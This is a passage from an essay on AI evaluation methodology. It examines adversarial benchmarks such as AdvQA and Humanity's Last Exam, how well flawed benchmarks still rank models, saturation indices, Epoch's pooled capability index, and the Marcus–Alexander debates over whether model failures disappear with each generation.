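| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Two of the four tests had become easier for models than for people. Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores year by year as new models appeared. TrickMe, a set of quiz questions, was the most adversarial in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2, which tests fact-checking, and Bamboogle, whose questions combine two facts, have had negative scores since 2022.

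AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues built themselves, declined least. Trivia experts wrote its questions in 2023 against fairly weak models, and an editor and the experts who later answered them removed the unclear ones. One question asks who is president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia". Questions written against weak models therefore exposed weaknesses in a much stronger one. This supports Kiela and colleagues' hope that some adversarial questions will remain hard for models newer than those they were written against.

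The comparison between datasets is less reliable, because the margin depends on which people answer. Bamboogle's respondents were all online workers, while AdvQA's also included eight teams of three or four trivia experts. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one Bamboogle respondent replied "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. A team of trivia experts would probably have raised Bamboogle's score.

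The penalty for ambiguity is also mild. δ is the mean deviation of a set of probabilities, so it can't exceed 0.5, and even the greatest possible disagreement removes only a third of an item's margin. The human editors probably did more than the formula could to keep bad questions out of AdvQA.

AdvScore addresses part of Bowman's objection, since a test that careful people fail would not get a positive score. Organisers can also use it to tell when a test needs renewing, if they can afford to collect human answers. But it measures how hard a test is for models relative to people, and doesn't estimate how often a model would fail on items that nobody had selected for being hard.

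### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The questions range from problems in category theory to how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A prize fund of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

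Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models. The organisers rejected questions that the models answered correctly, though a multiple-choice question could go forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced a question that defeated the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked and improved these questions in two rounds. The organisers also kept a further set private to detect models that had merely learned the public answers.

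On the finished exam, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and GPT-4o 2.7%. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design", because the process was meant to remove questions that models could already answer. They attribute the remaining marks to noise, since a model that fails a question once may guess the answer on another attempt. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, a leaderboard run by Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, also cautions against ranking models by small differences.

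About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. Somebody who picked options at random and left everything else blank could expect to score up to 0.24 × 0.2 = 4.8%, which is more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored. The two models scored lower because the organisers had kept multiple-choice questions on which models tended to choose wrong answers, not because they knew less than a random guesser.

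Phan and colleagues describe the scores as showing a significant gap between models and human experts. That gap may well have existed, but selecting questions that the models failed guaranteed low scores regardless of the gap's size. About four in five attempts failed to produce a question that defeated the models, so contributors had to discard or rework many questions that at least one model could answer. A random sample of their first attempts would have shown much better how models of the time compared with experts.

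Scores from later models are more informative because those models weren't used to select the questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the highest score by 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. This was just short of the 50% that Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly exceed by the end of 2025. Unless its training data included the public answers, Gemini 3 could solve many questions that the models of 2024 had failed. But the rise from 8.0% to 48.4% probably exaggerates progress on expert questions generally, because choosing questions that earlier models failed lowered the starting score.

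The upper end of the scale has a different problem, which is that some of the official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Someone who solved all 99 correctly would lose 16 marks. These were text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the share may differ elsewhere in the exam. According to an announcement that Phan and colleagues cite, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

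The selection process probably made this worse. When a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly appears to fail, and the question goes forward. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of proposed questions have wrong answers and that models solve 80% of the sound ones. Nearly all the faulty questions survive, along with only a fifth of the sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 9%:

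0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.09

Reviewers then have to find the errors in questions chosen for being exceptionally hard.

Artificial Analysis has already dropped the exam from its widely used set of tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the exam under "legacy evaluations", and the company's current index includes a test called HLE-Diamond. Selecting questions that the models of 2024 got wrong left room for scores to rise, but it didn't make the exam a permanent benchmark.

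### Where adversarial collection still helps

Bowman objects to storing one model's failures and using them to rank later models. But in the abstract of his keynote, printed in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), he accepts that adversarial collection is useful for producing training data, finding out when models fail and comparing models live. In a live comparison, the same writers could make the same number of attempts to fool each of two models, and the organisers would count the successes against each. Neither model would affect the contents of the other's test.

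For a fixed test, Bowman recommends that researchers decide which features of language and which subjects matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample of questions, and check it thoroughly. He thinks this slower work is affordable because a benchmark no longer needs a large training set, so the test can be small. Adversarial writing can still help identify the features worth including. Researchers can also make the test harder by selecting questions that unqualified people get wrong, rather than questions that a model gets wrong.

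Tests can also measure reliability on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in families of four. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts had to be easy to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to fail. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

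Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time would succeed on all four of four independent attempts about 89% of the time, since 0.97^4 ≈ 0.89. The stricter score still makes occasional failures easier to see, and it rises as those failures become rarer, unlike a score on a collection of failures.

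## Whether weak benchmarks still rank systems correctly

Researchers often need to know only which of two systems is better, and a benchmark can get that right even if its scores are far too high. Suppose that a shortcut gives away the answers to a share s of the items, and that a system uses the intended ability to get a share a of the rest right. Its score is

score = s + (1 − s) × a

If s is 0.3, a system with an a of 0.5 scores 65% and one with an a of 0.6 scores 72%. Both scores are too high, but the better system still ranks first, although the shortcut narrows the gap from 10 points to 7. If the shortcut solved 90% of the items, the two systems would average 95% and 96%. On a test of 1,000 items, only 100 would separate them, and the weaker system would score higher by chance about one time in fifteen, if the two made their mistakes independently.

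Now suppose that only the weaker system has learned the shortcut. It still scores 65%, while the better system scores 60% on every kind of item. The benchmark therefore ranks the weaker system first, and a larger test would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Nobody knows the true a of a real system, so researchers can't check a ranking directly. But they can check whether benchmarks with different flaws rank the same systems in the same order. If the rankings agree, the order isn't due to a flaw in just one benchmark, though it could still be due to a flaw they all share.

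### Twenty approaches to question answering

*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether improvements in reading comprehension systems carry over from one benchmark to another. Researchers had competed for years to top the SQuAD leaderboard, so their improvements might have worked only on SQuAD.

Liu and colleagues compared 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, each a design together with a training procedure, rather than finished systems. They trained each approach on a benchmark's training items and tested it on that benchmark's test items. They used 32 benchmarks and six training settings per approach, for a total of 3,840 experiments.

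They define the concurrence of two benchmarks as the correlation between the approaches' scores on one and their scores on the other. One of the correlations they use, Kendall's tau, depends only on the order of each pair of approaches:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. A τ of 0.8, above which Liu and colleagues call concurrence high, means that two benchmarks order 171 pairs the same way and 19 differently. These are SQuAD's results with five other benchmarks that people wrote:

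| Benchmark | Main difference from SQuAD | τ with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Much shorter passages | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles, with questions based on summaries | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Questions that people typed into a search engine | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions that need reasoning about numbers | 0.77 |

Some of this agreement was easy to get because the approaches differed so much in strength. Ten started from a pretrained language model such as BERT and answered between 81.5% and 89.1% of SQuAD's questions exactly right. The other ten scored between 64.9% and 73.0%. Of the 190 pairs, 100 match a strong approach with a much weaker one, and almost any sensible test will order those correctly. If two benchmarks agreed on all 100 and only by chance on the other 90, τ would still be about 0.53. SQuAD and QAMR agreed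 far more than that, but SQuAD and DROP may have agreed on only about three-quarters of the 90 closer pairs.

Liu and colleagues then tested how poor a benchmark could be and still reproduce SQuAD's ranking. Cutting SQuAD's training data from 88,000 items to 20,000 hardly changed the order (τ = 0.94 compared with the full version). With only 1,000 items, τ fell to 0.77.

Liu and colleagues also generated a benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its passages are strings of entries such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", and its questions are entries with a gap to fill. It contains no natural sentences, but it ranked the approaches much as SQuAD did. To answer, a system had to recognise different names for the same thing, such as "birthplace" and "place of birth". When they removed the alternative names, every approach scored almost perfectly.

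Another test used passages of 150 random words. A program made each question by taking the words around the answer, then dropping some, shuffling others and replacing others with related words. The test ranked the ten older approaches much as SQuAD did, but pretraining gave no advantage on it.

Agreement between benchmarks shows that a ranking is stable, but not which ability it reflects. Random words can't test reading comprehension, so if they produce the same ranking as SQuAD, SQuAD may have ranked the older approaches largely by how well they matched similar words. Jia and Liang exploited this weakness with their distracting sentences.

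Some benchmarks failed to reproduce the ranking. One was bAbI, a set of artificial tasks about a toy world, such as counting objects or finding a fact. Liu and colleagues used 11 of its 20 tasks. With 900 training items per task, most approaches either scored almost perfectly or did little better than guessing. With 9,000, nearly all scored almost perfectly on nearly every task. In both cases, the scores gave little basis for ranking the approaches.

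ReCoRD, whose questions are statements with a gap to fill, is a more relevant failure for adversarial tests because it excluded every item that a system called SAN answered correctly. On SQuAD, SAN did better than all ten older approaches and worse than all ten pretrained ones. ReCoRD's results agreed poorly with SQuAD's for the older approaches but well for the pretrained ones. Liu and colleagues offer the filter only as a possible explanation. This explanation fits the unstable rankings that Phang and colleagues got by filtering tests with strong models. It also suggests that a test made from one system's failures may fairly rank systems that are clearly better than that one.

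### Language models and unequal preparation

Liu and colleagues gave every approach the same training items. Language model developers choose their own, and researchers usually test the finished models without training them further. A developer might add practice questions in the style of a popular test, which can raise a model's score even if the model never sees the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from contamination and don't consider it malpractice, but show that it distorts comparisons between models. Unequal preparation can change the ranking because it raises some models' scores more than others.

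In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared how 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI, ranked 61 models. With the models as released, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that they ordered about 76% of pairs of models the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Even GSM8K and MathQA, both sets of maths word problems, had a τ of only 0.55.

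They then trained every model on up to 50,000 of a benchmark's training items before testing it, so that all the models had the same preparation. Repeating this for each model and benchmark produced 1,464 retrained models. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between GSM8K and MathQA was now 0.84, and the τ between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from only 0.23 to 0.74.

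The extra training might have created this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on Wikipedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For models trained only to predict text, perplexity before the extra training agreed with the benchmark rankings after it at 0.78, so the new order matched something already present in these models. The figure was only 0.51 for models also trained to follow instructions, so the check works less well for the kind of model most people use.

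Adversarial NLI's ranking of models also moved closer to their ranking by perplexity on Wikipedia. Agreement between the two rose from 0.40 with the models as released to 0.73 after all of them had been prepared for the test. A test that people wrote to defeat BERT and RoBERTa can therefore give a fairly ordinary ranking of other models.

Equal preparation leaves a benchmark's shortcuts in place but gives every model the same opportunity to learn them, which is closer to the case where a flaw leaves the order intact. Much of the agreement probably also comes from comparing models of very different sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues calculated a single number per model to account for as much of the variation in scores as possible, and it explained 70% of the variation before the preparation and 86% after. This number was higher for models trained with more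 computing, so the agreement may show mainly that larger models with more training learn new tasks better.

The method also differs from an ordinary test in that it measures how well a model can do after training. That is useful to somebody who plans to adapt the model, but not to somebody who will use it unchanged and needs its score as released. The method can also be hard to apply, because many benchmarks have no training items and some companies don't let outsiders retrain their models easily.

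*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) addresses the shortage of training items with a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model tries that question repeatedly, and training rewards correct answers, which teaches it the expected format. The model then answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards its most frequent answer. This second stage doesn't use the answer key.

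GSM8K and MathQA produced rankings with a correlation of 0.58 when the models were tested as released, and 0.91 after the new method was applied. These correlations are not on the same scale as Kendall's τ, so they don't show that the new method works better than the old one. The new method was faster in one trial with a small model on GSM8K, where it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times as long for training on a separate set of problems.

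The new method also greatly changed some comparisons. According to their developers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, scored an average of 27 points more than the original. This lead almost disappeared after all the models had been prepared, although a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. On a set of 500 maths problems, the published scores were 0.6% for a small Llama model and 50.0% for its fine-tuned version. After preparation, they were 40.5% and 46.3%. The small Llama model could learn to solve 40% of the problems from one worked example and its own guesses, so its original score must have understated its ability at maths.

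To check whether training on the test questions gives models an unfair advantage, even without the answers, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the 500 problems and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. A bigger concern is that majority voting rewards consistent answers even when they are wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a test of medical diagnosis, one model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. Training could similarly strengthen a shortcut that always leads a model to the same wrong answer. Wang and Heckel also say that the method doesn't suit programming tasks, because agreement between a model's attempts is a poor sign that its code works.

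### From machine-written to natural text

A language model can write a benchmark cheaply, but its text may be much easier to classify than human writing. Bommarito (2026) used *SHELF*, a collection of 62,899 documents written by 25 language models, to test whether such a benchmark can still rank systems. Each document had an assigned subject and genre from Library of Congress categories. He tested programs that turn text into embeddings by training a simple classifier to predict each document's subject from its embedding.

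Scores on SHELF did not carry over to natural text. A word-frequency classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 out of 1 on SHELF but 0.32 on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The rankings carried over much better. The order of 24 embedding models on SHELF had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their order on the Gutenberg passages and 0.77 with their order on real library catalogue records. The rank correlation between the two natural collections was 0.96.

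Bommarito also tested what happens when a flaw raises every system's score. The documents often contained words from their own labels, which made the subject easier to guess. He deleted those words and, as a control, deleted the same number of random words from another copy of each document. Removing the label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points, while removing random words made almost no difference. The label words had inflated the scores but barely affected the ranking, since the orders before and after their deletion had a correlation of 0.987.

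Difficulty had little effect on how the models ranked either. The best model scored 0.89 at choosing among 21 subjects and 0.26 at choosing among 133 genres, but the rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.82. An early run with nine models gave a correlation of 0.45, so comparing a handful of systems can be badly misleading.

These rank correlations are also uncertain. With 24 models, the 95% interval for the agreement with Gutenberg runs from 0.61 to 0.98. When Bommarito left out three models he considered less capable, the agreement with the catalogue records fell to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. Such a drop would be expected if large differences between models are easier to reproduce than small ones. All the embedding models had fewer than 600 million parameters, so the results may not extend to leading language models.

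### When the best systems score alike

A benchmark can rank weak and middling systems correctly and still be useless for choosing among the best. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to distinguish and near the highest level that any system seems able to reach. They call it stagnated if the scores are equally close but low, because a better kind of system might still pull ahead.

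Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n items. They first estimate the uncertainty of each score:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

They then divide the gap between the two scores by its combined uncertainty and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

If the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92% on 1,000 items, the saturation index is 0.79. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

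These figures depend heavily on the square root of n in the first formula. The usual standard error divides by n itself, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to stop a few huge test sets from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index in the example would fall from 0.79 to less than 0.001, and the benchmark would count as barely saturated. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 11 stayed in the same category out of five, but the order from least to most saturated changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the claim that some are more saturated than others.

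They also found that age and test-set size were the properties most consistently associated with saturation when all the properties were considered together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula. If the test in the example had 10,000 items and the scores were the same, the index would fall from 0.79 to 0.48.

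Keeping the test items secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but the comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were secret. Asking for free answers instead of multiple choice also made no measurable difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Two-thirds of the benchmarks had documented problems such as wrong labels or contamination. These were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, so researchers had had longer to find their faults.

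The index doesn't depend on how a benchmark ranks systems below the top five. A test that can't separate the leading models may still be a good way to compare small ones or to confirm that a new model is no worse than the old ones.

### Pooling imperfect tests

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a single test can't compare systems released many years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which resembles the item response theory behind AdvScore but treats a whole benchmark as a single item. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α (how sharply it separates models), then

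expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are equally difficult on this scale, at 145.4, but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI calculates that a model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates these two models more clearly but covers a narrower range. A model's expected score on it rises from 20% to 80% within about 13 points on the index, compared with about 35 for WeirdML.

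A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of competition maths problems and 19% on FrontierMath, which helps to show how much harder FrontierMath is. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, roughly the range in which a score is most informative about capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

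Pooling benchmarks handles some flaws well. If a shortcut raises every model's score on one benchmark, the program mostly treats that benchmark as easier, and the capability estimates barely change. If one model was trained for a single benchmark, its results on the others dilute the effect. The program also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight.

It can't correct an advantage that one model has on all the tests. Suppose that a developer has trained a model on questions in the style of most popular benchmarks, and that this is worth p points of capability on each of them. The formula then becomes

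expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C + p − D)))

Only the sum C + p affects the scores, so a model with a capability of 140 and ten points of practice gets the same scores as one with a capability of 150 and none. More benchmarks of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate C from p. Epoch AI estimates capability from benchmark scores alone, so its index has no independent way to tell the two apart. If every model had the same p, the ranking would still be right, but the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that p varies a good deal, at least among smaller open models.

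A single scale also assumes that models differ mainly in one respect. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty rating can be right for both. It adds that Epoch AI's own analysis suggests even models differ along more than one dimension. The post estimates four skills instead of one. If one model is better at programming and another at answering factual questions, their order on a single scale depends partly on how many tests of each kind are in the pool.

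## Whether failures disappear as systems improve

Both sides of the dispute expect developers to fix published failures and critics to find new ones, but they disagree about how easy the new ones will be to find. If failures come from a missing ability, new ones of the same kind should stay easy to find. If systems have the ability but only weakly, failures should become rarer and take more tries to find with each generation of systems.

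It can take several generations to tell these two cases apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 40% of one kind of question wrong. In the first case, the system isn't missing any ability, and the error rate halves with each generation. In the second, a missing ability causes errors on 5% of the questions, and only the remaining errors halve.

| Generation | Error rate if nothing is missing | Error rate if something is missing |
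|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 22.5% |
| Third | 10% | 13.8% |
| Fourth | 5% | 9.4% |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 7.2% |

On 80 questions, the two second-generation systems would make about 16 and 18 mistakes, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. By the fifth generation, a tester would need an average of about 40 random tries to find a failure in one system and 14 in the other. If a system is missing something, the average number of tries would never rise above 20, however many generations followed.

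### Fifteen prompts and three generations of GPT

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple sentences that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. GPT-2 gave five as the total when somebody put two trophies on a table and added another, and it gave Creole as the language that somebody who grew up in Mykonos speaks fluently. In June 2022 Alexander's *My Bet* tested nine of these prompts on the latest version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strict one is. GPT-3 gave the right number of trophies and answered Greek for the person from Mykonos, but it still gave a third of a litre as the amount of water left in a bottle that had broken and lost all its water.

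Alexander blamed some of the misses on the questions. GPT-3 had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he argued that an American writing in English wouldn't boast of speaking English. When he rewrote the prompt to be about a Trenton native's first language, GPT-3 answered "English". He is probably right about Trenton, but he also had to reword another question, about keys left in a pub, twice before he got a clearly correct answer. Rewording a question until a system gets it right has the same problem as rewording it until the system gets it wrong, although he showed every attempt and left these out of his score.

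Alexander's other six prompts came from Marcus and Davis's 2020 critique of GPT-3. In one, somebody absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead," while the newer version's continuation raised only the taste as a concern. In another, a table has to fit through a doorway. The original's solution was to saw the door in half, and the newer version's was to take the legs off the table. Alexander scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6, including half a mark for the prompt about a lawyer and a bathing suit.

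After GPT-4 came out in 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it all fifteen prompts and reported that it answered every one correctly. By then the prompts had been online for at least two and a half years, so the training data may have included discussions of them. Alexander had guarded against this with the GPT-2 prompts by also trying a similar question for each one.

Marcus offered to bet that a day with GPT-4 would turn up plenty of failures. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Marcus had also said that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one, which is roughly what one would expect if failures were becoming harder to find. They therefore disagreed less about GPT-4 than about later models. Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might, for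 example, beat a ten-year-old at such questions.

Alexander imagined a benchmark containing every reasoning problem that one might give a person. If GPT-2 solved 20% of them and GPT-3 solved 40%, he saw no reason why a later model couldn't reach 100%. But those two scores would look the same if the limit were 95%. He was close to 50-50 on whether pattern-matching grows into a model of the world as systems get bigger. He also admitted that fixing failures doesn't prove Marcus wrong, since an improved ELIZA might no longer restart the conversation when somebody typed "Hello" and still have nothing like human intelligence.

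Alexander also put Marcus's fifteen questions to a five-year-old, who got 11 right (73%), compared with 9.5 (63%) for GPT-3. He argued that a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so bad answers to these questions can come from a weaker version of the same ability. One child and a gap of 1.5 questions can't establish much. The questions also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because Marcus had published them as failures of earlier GPT models. Still, few critics who list a system's mistakes put the same questions to anyone else.

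### What re-testing only the failures can't detect

Alexander had re-tested only the prompts that an older model failed. Davis objected that this method can detect improvement but not decline, since a newer model can't do worse on those prompts than the older one did.

Chance alone can make such a test look like progress. Suppose that two versions of a model are equally good, and that each has an even chance of getting any of 80 prompts right. On average, the results would be:

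| | Second version right | Second version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First version right | 20 | 20 |
| First version wrong | 20 | 20 |

Both versions get 40 prompts right. But someone who re-tests only the first version's 40 failures will find that the second version gets 20 of them right, and may conclude that the developers have fixed half the problems. This test misses the 20 prompts that the first version got right and the second gets wrong. Someone who re-tests only six of the failures will see the second version get at least four right about one time in three.

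Real prompts aren't all coin tosses. If both versions get prompt i right with probability pᵢ, and their attempts are independent, the second version can be expected to repair this share of the first version's failures:

repaired share = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The share is one half if every pᵢ is one half, and zero if the model always fails the same prompts and always gets the others right. How much of Alexander's result could be chance therefore depends on how much GPT-3's answers to the same prompt varied.

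GPT-3's marks on commonsense prompts often varied with the sampling setting. Marcus and Davis (2020) list the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They ran most of the prompts twice, once at a setting that always gives the most probable continuation and once at a setting that adds some randomness. Of the first 22 prompts they ran both ways, 14 got different marks, and 13 of those got the better mark without randomness.

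The 2020 model, GPT-3, had already solved at least two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed. In the published failure on one prompt, it wrote that the door was sawed in half, but at the other setting it wrote that the table was taken apart. In another prompt, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. At one setting GPT-3 continued with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At the other it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

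Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, avoided this bias by giving the newer GPT-3 nearly the whole set, including the prompts that the older one had got right:

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 157 | 80 |
| Successes | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failures | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed answers | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

The 2022 version answered some prompts worse than the 2020 version had. When told that there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly counted seven frogs, and the 2022 version counted five. But Davis and Marcus found that the newer version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or go off on tangents, an improvement that hardly shows in the totals.

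There were too few tests to show how much GPT-3 had improved. The success rate rose by five points, with a standard error of about seven, assuming the tests are independent. That is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 18. Davis was right about Alexander's method, but his own numbers don't show that progress was slight.

Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game handled reasonably and didn't record how many they dropped, so the 157 tests could be most of what they tried or a small part of it. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from using the set to measure progress, though they used it for much the same purpose two years later. The set is also open to a milder form of Davis's objection, because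 it can't be used to detect whether later systems fail the discarded prompts that AI Dungeon handled.

Some of the marks are debatable too. In one prompt, a diner has no spoon and tries to drink his soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask his neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt itself already describes something people presumably don't do in restaurants.

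### A three-year bet on pictures

Alexander made a different bet in June 2022, with a commenter called Vitor. The image generators of the time could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly, for example by putting a fox's lipstick on an astronaut. Vitor thought that following such descriptions required a real model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 a system would correctly draw at least three of five prompts, with ten tries at each. One prompt described a stained-glass scene set in a library, where a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder.

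Alexander traces the results in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

| Date | System | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 |

Success depended partly on the judge. In September 2022 Alexander counted three correct prompts and declared victory, but professional raters at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, counted only one. Imagen 3's score of three is also Alexander's own count, and a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave it four. The failures lasted longer than many people expected. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but no model won that year. ChatGPT 4o later got all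 five prompts right on the first try, and the essayist Gwern, whom both bettors had agreed on as judge, accepted that Alexander had won.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but called the bet stupid, because developers can always train a system on a known set of prompts. He asked ChatGPT 4o to draw five characters on a stage in a given order, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

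Training on the old prompts can't explain the whole improvement. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that ChatGPT 4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, including one Marcus had found, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The prompts it still failed were longer or stranger. For example, it didn't get everything right when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key.

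Longer prompts would defeat even a system with no special weakness, because they give it more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each requirement right 90% of the time, it will draw a picture with five requirements correctly 59% of the time, but one with twelve only 28% of the time. It would then fail the longer prompt four times in a row about a quarter of the time. Marcus may also have found a narrower weakness, since many of his examples of failure involved unusual numbers of parts, such as a bear's heads, that few pictures show.

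He says he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and he predicts they will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He is predicting the right quantity, the effort needed to find new failures. But he gives no comparable time for the image generators of 2022, so his figure can't show whether failures had become harder to find. To measure that, the same people would have to try to fool each new system and keep a record of every attempt, like the one Nie and colleagues kept.

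### Old schemas and new trick questions

The longer history of Winograd schemas fits neither view neatly. On one version, BERT did no better than guessing, and DeBERTa, a few years later, was almost always right. Yet the later GPT-3.5 got about a third of Sun and Emami's altered sentences wrong. Failures had nearly disappeared on the original sentences but remained common on close variants, as Marcus would expect. GPT-3.5 was released in 2022, though, and the test needs repeating on each new generation of models to show whether failures on the variants are disappearing too.

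The more recent *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions meant to be trivial for people. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. Tang sorted the questions into 20 kinds of trap, with five questions each, based on published failures and some exploratory testing. Tang then tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

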